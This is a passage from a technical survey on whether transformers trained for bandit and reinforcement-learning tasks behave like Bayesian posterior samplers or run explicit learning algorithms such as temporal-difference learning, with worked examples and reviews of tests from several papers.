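| One success, one failure | 0.19 | 0.34 | B with probability 0.19 | A | A |
| Two successes, one failure | 0.52 | 0.56 | B with probability 0.52 | A | B |

Anyone testing a model therefore has to specify which agent they expect it to match and, for the Bayes-optimal agent, the number of steps. The predictions already differ when the context is empty. A model trained to maximise total reward should always start with B if tasks last ten steps and with A if they last two. An ideal DPT should give B a probability of 0.3 in both cases, because the optimal-action labels it learns from don't depend on the horizon. These predictions hold only if the training tasks are G and N in the proportions assumed here.

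The training losses also have different optimal agents. Ortega and colleagues point out that Thompson samplers are optimal for log-loss but not for expected reward. In the example, 30% of the labels for an empty context are B, so a model minimises its log-loss by predicting B with probability 0.3. The Bayes-optimal ten-step agent takes B with probability 1. Its log-loss on these labels would be infinite, because it gives A probability 0 and 70% of the labels are A.

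If an ideal DPT always takes the most probable action instead of sampling, it chooses A at every step in this example and never learns, like the greedy agent.

### When the best prediction never explores

With continuous actions, such as prices, a model often outputs a single number instead of a probability for each action. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, derived how the ideal model predicts optimal actions under different losses. Under cross-entropy, the log-loss used for DPT, it is a posterior sampler. Under squared error it outputs the posterior mean of the optimal actions, and under absolute error their posterior median. They call all three Bayes-optimal decision functions, meaning optimal at predicting the best action, which is different from earning the most reward.

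Their Proposition 4.3 shows how large the difference can be. A seller faces one of two equally likely markets. At price a, expected demand is 2 − a in the first market and 0.8 − 0.2a in the second, with random noise added in both. The price that maximises revenue is 1 in the first market and 2 in the second. A model trained with squared error first charges the average of these two prices, 1.5. At that price expected demand is 0.5 in both markets, so the sale provides no evidence about which market it is. The posterior probability of each market stays at one half, and the model charges 1.5 at every later step. Its regret after T sales is T/4 in the first market and T/20 in the second.

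The price of 1.5 plays the same role as action A, but it isn't the best price in either market. The model arrives at it by averaging two good prices, 1 and 2. A posterior sampler would charge one of those instead, and at either one, expected demand differs between the markets by 0.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as in the proof, the odds in favour of the true market typically reach about 3,000 to one after a hundred sales.

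The proof also has a version for linear bandits. Each action has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the unknown weights on them are either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The labels are the actions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the model plays their average, (½, ½), and earns ½ per step in either task when it could earn 1. This version is less convincing than the pricing example, where no action is best in both tasks, because here the action (1, 1) earns 1 in both.

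Wang and colleagues argue that this problem doesn't arise with discrete actions, where sampling from the model's predictions explores automatically. This is true of the ideal model, but *In-Context Curiosity* (2025) reports a lack of exploration in models trained with standard DPT on bandits. It traces this to training on a fixed dataset and adds a training term that favours arms with uncertain rewards. The two positions are compatible, because a model that has learned inaccurate probabilities for some contexts can commit to a misleading arm too early, even if it samples every action from its predictions.

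### Why trained models don't get stuck

Proposition 4.3 predicts that an ideal model's regret grows steadily in such problems, but Wang and colleagues never saw this in their experiments. They attribute the difference to prediction errors, which make a trained transformer's actions deviate slightly from the ideal ones and so act as exploration.

In the pricing example, suppose the model charges 1.5 + e instead of 1.5. Expected demand then differs between the two markets by 0.8e, so sales start to carry information, and identifying the market takes a number of sales proportional to 1/e². Once the model knows the market, errors of size e still cost an amount proportional to e² per sale. Over T sales, the costs before and after identification balance when e is about T^(−1/4), and total regret then grows only as √T. *OMGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on operations problems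 such as pricing and stock control, proves a bound of this order for a pricing model whose random errors have that size.

The general result in the 2024 paper bounds regret, up to constants and logarithms of T, by

Δ₁ × T + (log k)/Δ₂

where k is the number of possible tasks and Δ₁ is the most reward per step that the errors can cost. Δ₂ is the least information that any of the model's actions gives for telling the true task from another. Both quantities are assumptions about the trained model, and the paper itself calls them stylised. Errors in the wrong form would not help. If an agent in the two-action example always takes its most probable action, and its probability for B is off by a few percentage points, it still takes A every time.

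Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, found similar unplanned exploration with a different training method. They trained a language model to estimate the value of each arm in three-armed bandits and had it choose the arm with the highest estimate. When they trained it to count only the current episode's reward, which should produce a greedy agent, its choices still varied early in a task and settled down later, and its performance hardly dropped. They attribute this to a "pseudo-Thompson sampling" effect, in which the estimates vary with incidental details of a long, noisy context, much as random draws would. In a grid world, where finding the goal takes several moves, however, counting future episodes raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67, on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1.

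### Greedier, and better over short horizons

Wang, Pan and colleagues tested a transformer on bandits with 20 arms, linear bandits, pricing and a stock-ordering problem. Over 100 steps, it had lower regret than each standard algorithm they compared it with, including versions of Thompson sampling. They attribute this to the transformer having learned the distribution of tasks in training, which the standard algorithms did not know, and to its acting more greedily. The standard algorithms are designed to do well in the long run, so they give up early reward for information that has little use when few steps remain.

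That comparison mixes the two reasons, but another of their experiments separates them. They gave agents that compute the exact posterior the true prior over four possible tasks. On the 20-armed bandit, the transformer still had lower regret than posterior sampling, which chose worse actions in the early steps. On the linear bandit, the transformer had lower regret than posterior averaging, which was slower to reach the best action. Wang and colleagues conclude that the transformer can be greedier than a posterior sampler while exploring more than a posterior averager.

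The two-action example shows why acting greedily can help even when both agents have the right prior. Over five steps, the greedy agent earns 3.00 and the posterior sampler earns 2.90. If cross-entropy training had fully succeeded and the developers sampled the model's actions, the transformer would have matched the posterior sampler. Lower regret than the sampler's therefore means better performance, but it is also evidence that the transformer doesn't match the sampler exactly.

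Greedier play can also fail badly in some tasks even when its average regret is low. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes language models trained further on bandits, some by imitating an expert and some by reinforcement learning. They performed about as well as Thompson sampling and UCB, an algorithm that picks the arm with the highest plausible value. But they were more likely than the original models to stop exploring too early and fail badly. Similarly, in the two-action example, the greedy agent's average regret over ten steps is 0.90, close to the sampler's 0.81. All of this regret comes from task G, where the greedy agent loses 3 of the 9 wins it could have expected.

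## Testing whether a trained model matches the reference agent

Later papers often apply the DPT theorem to trained models, although it covers only ideal training. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, for example, cites it as rigorous proof that supervised pretraining amounts to implicit posterior sampling. To test such claims, researchers have compared the rewards, action probabilities, and internal states of trained models with those of posterior samplers and Bayes-optimal agents. Similar rewards are the easiest to establish, but they are usually the weakest evidence that a model matches the reference agent.

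### Reward earned

Lee and colleagues ran DPT for 500 steps on each of 200 new five-armed bandits, whose rewards were normally distributed around each arm's mean with a standard deviation of 0.3. DPT's cumulative regret matched that of both Thompson sampling and UCB. In an offline test, they gave each method a finished dataset and measured how far the chosen arm's mean fell below the best arm's. DPT again matched Thompson sampling and clearly beat two simpler rules, one that picks the arm with the highest average reward and a cautious one that picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound.

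These results show that DPT explores well and handles noisy data, but they don't show that it samples from a posterior. UCB, which has no prior and doesn't choose at random, also had regret close to DPT's. The Thompson sampler in the comparison wasn't quite the agent that the theorem describes, because it had a normal prior, while the arm means in training were uniform between 0 and 1.

Average reward can also hide large differences between agents. In the ten-step example with actions A and B, the greedy agent's average regret was 0.90 and the posterior sampler's was 0.81. In a sample of 200 tasks, chance would typically move the greedy agent's average by about 0.10, so an experiment of this size could easily fail to distinguish the two agents, even though the posterior sampler explores and the greedy agent never does.

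A match in reward is stronger evidence when the reference is the Bayes-optimal agent. Many policies can earn as much as a posterior sampler, but none can earn more on average than the Bayes-optimal agent. A model that matches its average reward can depart from optimal play only in contexts that are rare or where the mistake loses little reward. Mikulik and colleagues made this comparison with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, which they trained to maximise reward on four kinds of two-armed bandit with episodes of 20 steps. They compared rewards instead of choices because several actions can be equally good. Over 500 test episodes, networks from ten separate training runs earned practically the same reward as an agent that used Gittins indices. The runs differed early in training and then converged on very similar behaviour. Gittins indices are optimal only for discounted play without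 a fixed end, so for 20-step episodes this agent only approximates the Bayes-optimal one, though probably closely.

If a model earns clearly less than an exactly computed reference agent, it doesn't match that agent. The same is true if it earns clearly more than a posterior sampler with the right prior. By this test, the transformer that beat exact posterior sampling on a 20-armed bandit didn't match the sampler.

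### Action probabilities

Comparing decisions one context at a time removes much of this ambiguity. The experimenter gives the model and the reference agent the same context and measures how far apart their action probabilities are. This is often done with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. If one takes B with probability 0.30 and the other with probability 0.35, and both otherwise take A, the distance is 0.05. A match across a wide range of contexts would support the weak claim that the model acts as if it had inferred the task.

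Trained networks have come very close to matching the reference agent in pure prediction. Mikulik and colleagues gave LSTMs and exact Bayesian predictors the same sequences in ten tasks, including coin tosses, draws from three categories and normally distributed numbers. Their predictions were almost indistinguishable. For decisions, Wang and colleagues compared their pretrained transformer with the ideal decision function for its training loss in bandits, pricing and stock ordering. Over 10,000 decisions per task, the two nearly agreed, but the differences grew as the number of possible tasks increased.

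A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the model might be a posterior sampler whose prior differs from the one the experimenter assumed. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by testing two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet, whatever its prior.

#### The same evidence must give the same probabilities

After n pulls, the posterior is proportional to

P(task) × Π P(r_t | a_t, task)

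where the product runs over the pulls, a_t is the arm and r_t the reward. The order of the factors doesn't affect the product. Rearranging the records therefore leaves the posterior unchanged, and a posterior sampler's action probabilities with it.

Often the agent can discard even more. Let N_i be the number of pulls of arm i and S_i the total reward from it. If arm i wins with probability p_i and every reward is 0 or 1, the product equals

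Π p_i^(S_i) × (1 − p_i)^(N_i − S_i)

with one factor for each arm. If rewards are normal with mean μ_i and a known standard deviation σ, the part of the product that depends on the task is

exp( Σ (μ_i S_i − μ_i² N_i / 2) / σ² )

In both cases, the task's probability depends on the context only through N_i and S_i. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 from an arm therefore provide the same evidence as two rewards of 0.5. Two contexts with the same counts and totals must lead to the same action probabilities, a condition Chen and colleagues call sufficient-statistic invariance. For linear bandits, the statistic combines the counts and totals with the arms' known features.

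#### Expected later probabilities must equal present ones

The other condition is the martingale property, which earlier researchers had used to test language models. Suppose an agent predicts its own future actions and rewards and works out its action probabilities after each possible future. The average of those later probabilities must equal its present ones:

E[ π(a | context after m more steps) | present context ] = π(a | present context)

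This follows from the definition of a posterior sampler. Its probability of taking action a is the expected value, given the context, of K(a | task), the fixed rule for acting in each task. Averaging its later probability of taking a over what the next m steps might reveal gives the same value. New evidence can change a consistent agent's beliefs, but the agent can't expect the change to go in a particular direction.

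In the two-action example, a posterior sampler starts by taking B with probability 0.30. If it tries B, it succeeds with probability 0.41, and its probability of taking B next rises to 0.66. It fails with probability 0.59, and its probability of taking B next falls to 0.05. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05, which is again 0.30. If it tries A, its probability of taking B stays at 0.30 whatever the outcome.

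The Bayes-optimal agent does not have this property. With ten steps to go, it takes B with probability 1. After a failure it switches to A, so its expected probability of taking B on the next step is 0.41. Its inference is exact, but its choices also depend on the value of information. Failing a martingale test therefore rules out posterior sampling, but not Bayesian inference in general. Sufficient-statistic invariance holds for both agents, as long as the number of remaining steps is the same and ties don't matter.

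#### What Chen and colleagues found

Chen and colleagues tested DPT and two variants on Gaussian, Bernoulli (rewards of 0 or 1) and linear bandits. They needed the variants because DPT predicts only actions, while a martingale test also requires predicted rewards. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in histories produced by Thompson sampling.

To test invariance, they altered each context but kept the counts and totals the same. They either sorted the records from lowest to highest reward or replaced each reward with its arm's average plus random noise, with the noise adjusted to preserve the arm's total. They could not use replacement for Bernoulli bandits, whose rewards must be 0 or 1. Each test used 5,000 new tasks, with one context per task, and checked whether the change shifted any arm's probability on average. For the martingale tests,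 they fixed one starting context for each kind of bandit and each way of gathering data, had the model generate 5,000 continuations, and compared the average later probabilities with those at the starting context.

The table shows how many tests rejected the hypothesis of no average difference at the 5% level. The tests cover different context lengths and include both contexts from a fixed source and contexts the model gathered itself.

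| Model | Invariance tests rejected | Martingale tests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | Not applicable |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Both exceptions came from GDPT on Bernoulli bandits, starting from a context the model had gathered itself. Extending a 50-pull context by 100 pulls gave a p-value of 0.099, and extending a 100-pull context by 400 pulls gave 0.094. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true average difference were zero.) Five more tests in this setting had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, which is weak evidence against the martingale property when there are 80 tests. GDPT therefore came closest to satisfying the property in this setting, although failing to reject it doesn't prove that it holds.

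The researchers also checked whether sensitivity to order was the main cause. They trained new versions of DPT and DPT′ on bandits with normal rewards, using an architecture that ignores the order of the records. Sorting then had no effect, as the architecture guarantees. Both models still failed every reward-replacement test, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test.

#### How much the rejections show

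DPT's p-values alone don't show whether the effect is large enough to matter in practice, because with 5,000 samples even tiny differences become statistically significant. If the change in an arm's probability varies across contexts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an average shift of 0.2 points is enough to reject the hypothesis of no difference. Many of DPT's p-values are far smaller than such a shift would produce. A p-value of 10⁻¹⁵⁰ corresponds to an average shift of about 0.4 standard deviations, which indicates a systematic effect. But if the standard deviation is only one percentage point, that shift is less than half a point.

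The altered contexts are also very unusual. With 50 different rewards, only one of about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders runs from lowest to highest. The replacement noise was uniform between −1 and 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.3 in training. In training, the rewards from 100 pulls of one arm would almost always have a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.36. An ideal DPT would ignore the larger spread because it would treat the noise level as fixed, as it was in every training task. A real network had almost no opportunity to learn this, since its training included no such data.

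Random shuffling would produce more ordinary contexts, but it doesn't work with a test that averages signed differences. If the contexts are already in random order, shuffling doesn't change their distribution, so the average signed difference is zero even for a model that is very sensitive to order. The average absolute difference would be a better measure. It would also detect violations that cancel out across contexts, which the signed average misses, so passing the signed test would be only limited support for invariance.

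The reward-replacement test assumes that the model treats the noise level of the rewards as known. A posterior sampler that was unsure of the noise level would rightly treat widely scattered rewards as weaker evidence, and would fail the test. Chen and colleagues state this condition for DPT and argue that the variants satisfy it because their reward predictions are normal distributions. But a normal prediction for the next reward doesn't establish that the model treats the noise level as known. The sorting test needs a weaker assumption, that the model treats each reward as depending only on the task and the chosen arm. A model that expected arms to change over time would violate even this assumption.

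The martingale results for DPT′ have a more basic problem. As the paper describes it, this model learns to predict the reward of the best action. When it generates a continuation, it pairs each sampled action with a reward suited to a task where that action is best, and then treats the pair as ordinary evidence. In the two-action example, an ideal DPT′ would take B with probability 0.30 and, whenever it did, predict a success with probability 0.9 instead of 0.41. Its average probability of taking B on the next step would be

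0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.39

An ideal DPT′ would therefore fail the martingale test even though its action probabilities exactly matched those of a posterior sampler. This is a form of self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the task. GDPT avoids this problem because it learns from the rewards that followed each action. Its results are more informative, but each test starts from a single context and depends on the quality of the reward predictions as well as the action probabilities.

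Together, the tests are good evidence that these networks are not exact posterior samplers of the assumed kind. They don't establish how far the networks deviate on the contexts they normally receive. Deviations can have little effect on performance. On bandits with normal rewards, GDPT's regret stayed close to that of Thompson sampling, and so did the quality of DPT′'s choices from fixed datasets. Total variation distance from Thompson sampling measures the mismatch more directly, and it remained above zero for both models on fixed datasets. However, even an ideal model would differ from a Thompson sampler whose prior is slightly wrong, as it was in the original DPT experiments.

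### Internal states

Behavioural tests can't establish the strong claim that the network's internal states track the posterior or a sufficient statistic. Mikulik and colleagues tested this claim using simulation between state machines, a concept from theoretical computer science. A state machine's current state and input together determine its output and next state. An LSTM with fixed weights is a state machine whose state is its memory. A Bayesian agent that predicts coin tosses is also a state machine, and its state is the number of heads and tails so far.

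Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ translates every state of N into a state of M and meets two requirements:

- When both machines receive the same inputs, translating N's state at any step gives the state that M is in.
- Given the same input, N in any state and M in the translated state produce the same output.

If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

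Trained networks can meet these requirements only approximately. The researchers first reduced the LSTM's memory, which held 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits, to the same number of dimensions as the Bayesian agent's statistic, between two and four. These dimensions captured 88% to 97% of the variation in the memory. They then trained a small separate network to serve as φ, using 500 episodes in which both agents received the same inputs, and tested it on 500 others. Finally, they measured the errors in the translated states and the differences between the outputs.

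The Bayesian agent simulated the trained network well, but the network did not always simulate the Bayesian agent accurately. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to information that the network keeps and the Bayesian agent discards. After heads-tails-heads and after tails-heads-heads, the Bayesian agent is in the same state, two heads and one tail, but the network may be in two different states. Mapping both network states to "two heads, one tail" is easy, but in the other direction φ has to map "two heads, one tail" to a single network state, which can't match both. Some of the error may also come from the method, which filled in the missing dimensions of the LSTM's memory with their average values.

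In the bandit tasks, φ could often translate the states of untrained networks into the Bayesian agent's states about as accurately as it could for trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network maps each history to its own point in memory, from which another network can recover the counts. Recovering the counts from a model's memory is therefore poor evidence that the model uses them.

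A network that stored its whole history and always acted optimally would also pass the test in the successful direction, because the counts can be computed from the history. A pass therefore shows only that the memory keeps the relevant information and that the outputs agree with it. Only the reverse direction tests whether the network has reduced its history to that information. Failing it is not evidence against Bayesian behaviour, because training rewards good actions and predictions but does not reward discarding the rest of the history.

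*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) applied the same method to two-armed bandits. It started from the premise that the states of ordinary recurrent agents differ from the minimal Bayesian states even when their policy converges to the optimal policy. Adding modules trained to predict the agent's future observations brought its states closer to the Bayesian ones. The training target therefore partly determines how compactly a network represents its evidence, and this compactness can change without much change in behaviour.

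The LSTM results and DPT's failures are compatible. The LSTMs learned to maximise reward on two arms over 20 steps, while DPT learned to predict action labels from up to 500 pulls of five arms. Both groups of researchers also found signs that networks retain information about order. A transformer can attend to its whole context at every step, so it has no single fixed-size memory to compare with the counts, and the LSTM results don't directly apply to it.

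### Which histories to test on

Every comparison of action probabilities or internal states also depends on which contexts the experimenter uses. A model can match the reference agent closely on the kind of history it saw in training but poorly on the histories it produces itself, which may be rare in its training data. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can generate the model's own histories before training finishes, because they depend on the trained weights.

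As with compliant data sources, the mismatch doesn't change the ideal model, but it matters for real networks because, with limited capacity and data, training mainly reduces errors on the most common histories. In a five-armed bandit, for example, a competent model's later contexts contain mostly pulls of the best arm, while training contexts that favour a randomly chosen arm favour the wrong one four times out of five.

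As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose adding the model's own histories to the training data. In their main experiments, training began with 50 rounds on histories from a fixed policy. For the next 80 rounds, two-thirds of the histories came from the current version of the transformer. The labels were always the optimal actions. Test regret was clearly lower than after 130 rounds on the fixed policy alone. They found the same improvement for the DPT architecture on a 20-armed bandit. The proportion of histories from the transformer mattered little, except that performance fell when 90% still came from the fixed policy.

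Their theory gives a corresponding bound. The expected loss in deployment exceeds the training loss by at most the usual statistical error plus a term proportional to

T × ( κ × d(fixed policy, final model) + (1 − κ) × d(earlier model, final model) )

Here T is the number of steps, κ is the share of histories from the fixed policy, and d is a distance between the distributions of histories that two policies produce. Histories from a recent version of the model make the bound smaller because that version behaves much like the final one.

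The most relevant test contexts for a model that will gather its own data are therefore the ones it gathers. Chen and colleagues included such contexts, and Mikulik and colleagues used the trained network's own bandit histories as input to both agents. But testing on these contexts alone can miss serious faults. If a model always takes A in the two-action example, its histories contain no results from B, so the test doesn't show how it would react if B succeeded. Adding contexts gathered by the reference agent or by random play covers such cases. A model that will work from fixed datasets needs to be tested on datasets like those it will receive.

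### What "approximately Bayesian" can mean

No trained network will match an ideal agent exactly, so the useful question is how large the difference is. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, provide a way to measure it for prediction. Their model sees examples of an unknown function and predicts its value f at a new point. The best prediction under squared error is the posterior mean, f̄. For any model prediction M,

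E[(f − M)² | context] = (M − f̄)² + Var(f | context)

Averaged over contexts, the first term on the right is the Bayes gap, the error that comes from not matching the Bayesian predictor. The second is the posterior variance, which remains even for the Bayesian predictor because the context doesn't fully identify the function. Better training can reduce the Bayes gap, but reducing the posterior variance requires more evidence in the context.

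The two-action example shows why the total error doesn't reliably measure the gap. Before any evidence, B's success rate is 0.9 with probability 0.3 and 0.2 with probability 0.7, so the posterior mean is 0.41 and the variance is about 0.103. A model that predicts 0.45 adds only 0.0016 to the error, less than 2% of the total. After many trials of B, the variance would be close to zero, and the same discrepancy would account for nearly all of the error. Judged by the share of error it adds, a model can therefore look almost perfectly Bayesian early in a task and clearly not so later, even if its predictions stay equally far from the posterior mean.

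DPT's expected log-loss during training splits the same way, into the entropy of the posterior over best actions and the divergence between that posterior and the model's probabilities. If the model gives B a probability of 0.35 where the posterior gives 0.30, the divergence is 0.006 and the entropy is 0.61. A difference that small is hard to see in the training loss, so measuring it requires calculating the posterior and comparing it directly with the model's probabilities.

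Wakayama and Suzuki made such a comparison for regression, using a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions for which they could compute the exact Bayesian prediction. The Bayes gap of a GPT-2-style transformer generally shrank as they increased the number of training sequences or the number of examples in each. A formula that combined the two quantities explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas with only one of them explained 3% or less. With enough training, the model's error closely tracked the exact predictor's. After a few examples, it approached the error of a predictor that was given the function's family in advance. "Provably Bayesian" in the title means that the Bayesian predictor is the target and that, under stated assumptions, an upper bound on the gap falls with more training data. The bound applies to a simplified transformer that gives all examples equal weight.

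They also prove that when the distribution of inputs changes after training, the Bayes gap changes by at most an amount proportional to the size of the shift. This resembles the bound for histories gathered by another policy, but their theory assumes inputs are drawn independently. A decision-maker's early choices determine what it sees later, so small errors can lead it into contexts where its errors are larger.

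For a model that acts, "approximately Bayesian" can describe single choices or the whole course of a task. Suppose a model's action probabilities are always within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the reference agent's. If the two agents face the same task and their random draws are matched as closely as possible, they will make identical choices for ten steps with a probability of at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Over 500 steps, this lower bound is almost zero. Their regret may still be similar, because an agent can often recover from a poor choice by learning from later rewards. A claim that a model is approximately Bayesian is therefore testable only if it specifies the reference agent, the contexts, the measure of distance and the number of steps.

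Measuring the gap between the model and the right Bayesian agent also requires an exact posterior, which is available only for simple tasks with a known prior. The tests for invariance and the martingale property don't need one, so they still work when the training distribution is too complex to write down. They can reveal an inconsistency, but they can't measure the gap.

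## Distinguishing task inference from an explicit learning algorithm

A network could match its reference agent in every context without inferring which task it faces. It could instead run a general learning algorithm whose answers agree with Bayes' rule on tasks like those in training. To support this explanation, researchers have to show that a transformer can run such an algorithm in its activations and that ordinary training leads it to do so. Proofs have established the first point for many algorithms, but there is less evidence for the second.

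### What a transformer can carry out

Lin and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist for three algorithms. One is LinUCB, which handles linear bandits. It first estimates the unknown feature weights w from past actions a_j and rewards r_j by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (r_j − a_j·w)² + λ|w|²

The second term keeps the estimate small while data are scarce. LinUCB then adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward and chooses the action with the highest total. The bonus is larger for actions whose features it has rarely tried.

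In the constructed transformer, successive layers solve the regression by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves w in the direction that reduces this sum. A layer can perform one such step because the step adds up the prediction errors of all past records, and attention can compute weighted sums over the context. Lin and colleagues use accelerated gradient descent to reduce the number of layers. Their transformer for Thompson sampling solves the same regression and also approximates a matrix square root, which it needs to draw random weights with the right spread.

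The third algorithm, UCB value iteration, is for Markov decision processes. It estimates rewards and transitions from counts, adds bonuses for rarely tried actions, and plans backwards from the last step of an episode. The construction uses 2H + 8 layers for episodes of H steps. Increasing the number of episodes requires wider layers, but not more of them.

Training may produce weights quite different from those of the constructed transformers. Lin and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to imitate LinUCB, and its regret over 200 steps was close to LinUCB's. But they report that in early experiments their trained models did poorly when the reward distribution shifted or the runs got longer. The constructed transformers approximate their algorithms on all inputs, while the guarantee for trained ones covers only the training distribution. Lin and colleagues leave open which algorithm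 the trained networks run.

### Temporal-difference learning, one step per layer

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser et al., 2024) provides better evidence that training can produce an algorithm. The network estimates the value of a state but doesn't choose actions. A state's value is the future reward that a fixed policy will collect from there, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. Each state s has a list of features φ(s), and the estimated value is w·φ(s).

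The context is a table with one column per observed transition, containing the state's features, the next state's features multiplied by γ, and the reward R. Wang, Blaser and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, each layer performs the update

w ← w + (α/n) × Σ [ R + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s) ] × φ(s)

where the sum runs over the n transitions, s′ is the next state and α sets the step size. The square bracket is the temporal-difference error, the amount by which the reward and the next state's value exceed the current estimate.

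The network stores temporal-difference errors rather than w itself. In each transition's column, the entry that starts as the reward becomes that transition's error, and every layer recalculates it from the errors in the other columns. A final column contains the state to evaluate, with zero in place of a reward and a next state. The same arithmetic turns its reward entry into minus the state's estimated value.

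Suppose an agent moves from state 1 to state 2 without reward and then leaves state 2 with a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. If each state has its own feature and each update corrects the whole error, the first layer gives state 2 a value of 1 and leaves state 1 at zero. The second layer raises state 1 to 0.9. The reward affects the value of one earlier state with each additional layer, so a three-layer network of this kind would give a value of zero to a state five steps before the reward.

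The researchers trained a three-layer network, with the same weights in each layer, on randomly generated versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem. They trained it only to estimate values well and let training adjust every weight. On average over 30 runs, the weights after 4,000 tasks closely matched the construction, apart from scaling. The same architecture can also represent a related algorithm called residual gradient, but training led to temporal-difference learning.

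This is a clear case of "does implement", but the conditions favoured it. With four features per state, the network had only 162 trainable parameters, which left little room to store separate solutions for many tasks. The main experiments used linear attention, a simplified form that suits this kind of update, although the researchers report the same overall conclusion for standard attention. The network was itself trained with temporal-difference learning. The algorithm did not appear when the transition probabilities or the features were the same in every task, so the variety of training tasks affects which computation a network learns, even when the result is a general algorithm.

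*One for All* (2026) later proved a similar result for a non-linear transformer, although its value estimates contain a constant bias. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) gave a construction that improves a policy rather than only evaluating a fixed one.

### Prediction errors in a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for the same algorithm in Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict text. In their first task, the model chose left or right twice per episode and could earn a reward only after the second choice. They did 100 runs of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run. Llama often found the best route.

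To search Llama's activations, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few active features. One feature, in block 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference errors of a Q-learning agent, which learns the values of actions by temporal-difference learning. When they set this feature to zero, Llama earned significantly less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the feature least correlated with the errors to zero did not make its choices less like Q-learning.

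These interventions are good evidence that Llama uses the feature. They don't show that Llama runs temporal-difference learning, because Bayesian inference can involve prediction errors too. Take an arm that wins with an unknown probability, every value equally likely beforehand. If m is the expected probability after n pulls and the next reward is r, the exact Bayesian update is

new m = m + (r − m)/(n + 3)

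The estimate moves by a fraction of the prediction error r − m, and the fraction shrinks as evidence grows. A network doing exact inference in this form would contain an error-like signal and would perform worse if that signal were removed.

The behavioural fit doesn't show whether Llama infers the task or runs a learning algorithm either. Demircan and colleagues compared Q-learning with a version that ignored future rewards and a model that repeated earlier choices, but not with a Bayesian agent. Q-learning fitted best, with a total log-loss of 2,729 against 2,864 for the version without future rewards. If this total covers the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, Q-learning assigned each choice an average probability of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

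In another of their experiments, Llama read a random walk through a graph and predicted the next node, without any rewards. Its features correlated more strongly with the errors of a temporal-difference learner (up to 0.60) than with the surprise of a learner that counted transitions (up to 0.18). This favours temporal-difference learning over simple counting, at least for this task.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that encode similar errors while a language model reasons through a problem. The paper compares their activity with changes in expected reward, which it estimates by having the model complete the problem many times from successive points in its reasoning. Any system that tracks its chances of success could produce such a signal, regardless of how it learned.

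### One computation, two descriptions

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for information-processing systems, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies to AI. The computational level describes the problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the steps that approximate this solution, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. Bayesian models usually belong to the computational level, while gradient descent and temporal-difference learning belong to the algorithmic level. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) accordingly argues that researchers can identify gradient descent in particular settings "without violating the Bayesian view".

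Ridge regression shows how completely the descriptions can coincide. If the unknown weights have a normal prior centred on zero and the noise is normal, the ridge estimate is exactly the posterior mean, provided that λ equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Suppose there is one action with an unknown mean reward, both variances are 1, and three pulls have given a total reward of 3. The posterior mean is 3/4. A network could reach it by gradient descent, with each layer computing

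w ← w + 0.1 × (3 − 4w)

The estimate starts at zero, moves to 0.30, 0.48 and 0.59 over the first three layers, and reaches 0.745 after ten. This network runs a learning algorithm and also infers the posterior mean. The prior enters through the number 4, which is the three pulls plus λ, and the network contains no list of possible tasks. Training can shape such an algorithm in other ways too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a learned rule can rescale its steps to suit typical training inputs, and so converge faster on them.

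The term "Thompson sampling" causes some confusion because it refers to both a procedure, drawing a task and solving it, and the resulting action probabilities. An ideal DPT produces the same probabilities without having to perform those steps.

The dispute is therefore only about the level of description when the algorithm gives the Bayesian answer, but the two accounts predict different behaviour when it does not. For example, a temporal-difference network with too few layers would undervalue states far from a reward, even if a Bayesian agent could infer their value from the same context. The algorithm's answers can also differ from the Bayesian ones on tasks outside training. And anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by editing its activations needs to know which quantities the model uses.

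### Four observations that could separate them

The two-action example gives definite predictions for both task inference and an explicit learning algorithm. Action B is rewarded with probability 0.9 in task G, which has a prior probability of 0.3, and with probability 0.2 in task N. The table compares exact task inference with a simple value update that starts from the same estimate and moves it a fifth of the way towards each result.

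| Results of B so far | Estimated chance that B pays: task inference | Estimated chance that B pays: value update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| One success | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Three successes | 0.88 | 0.70 |
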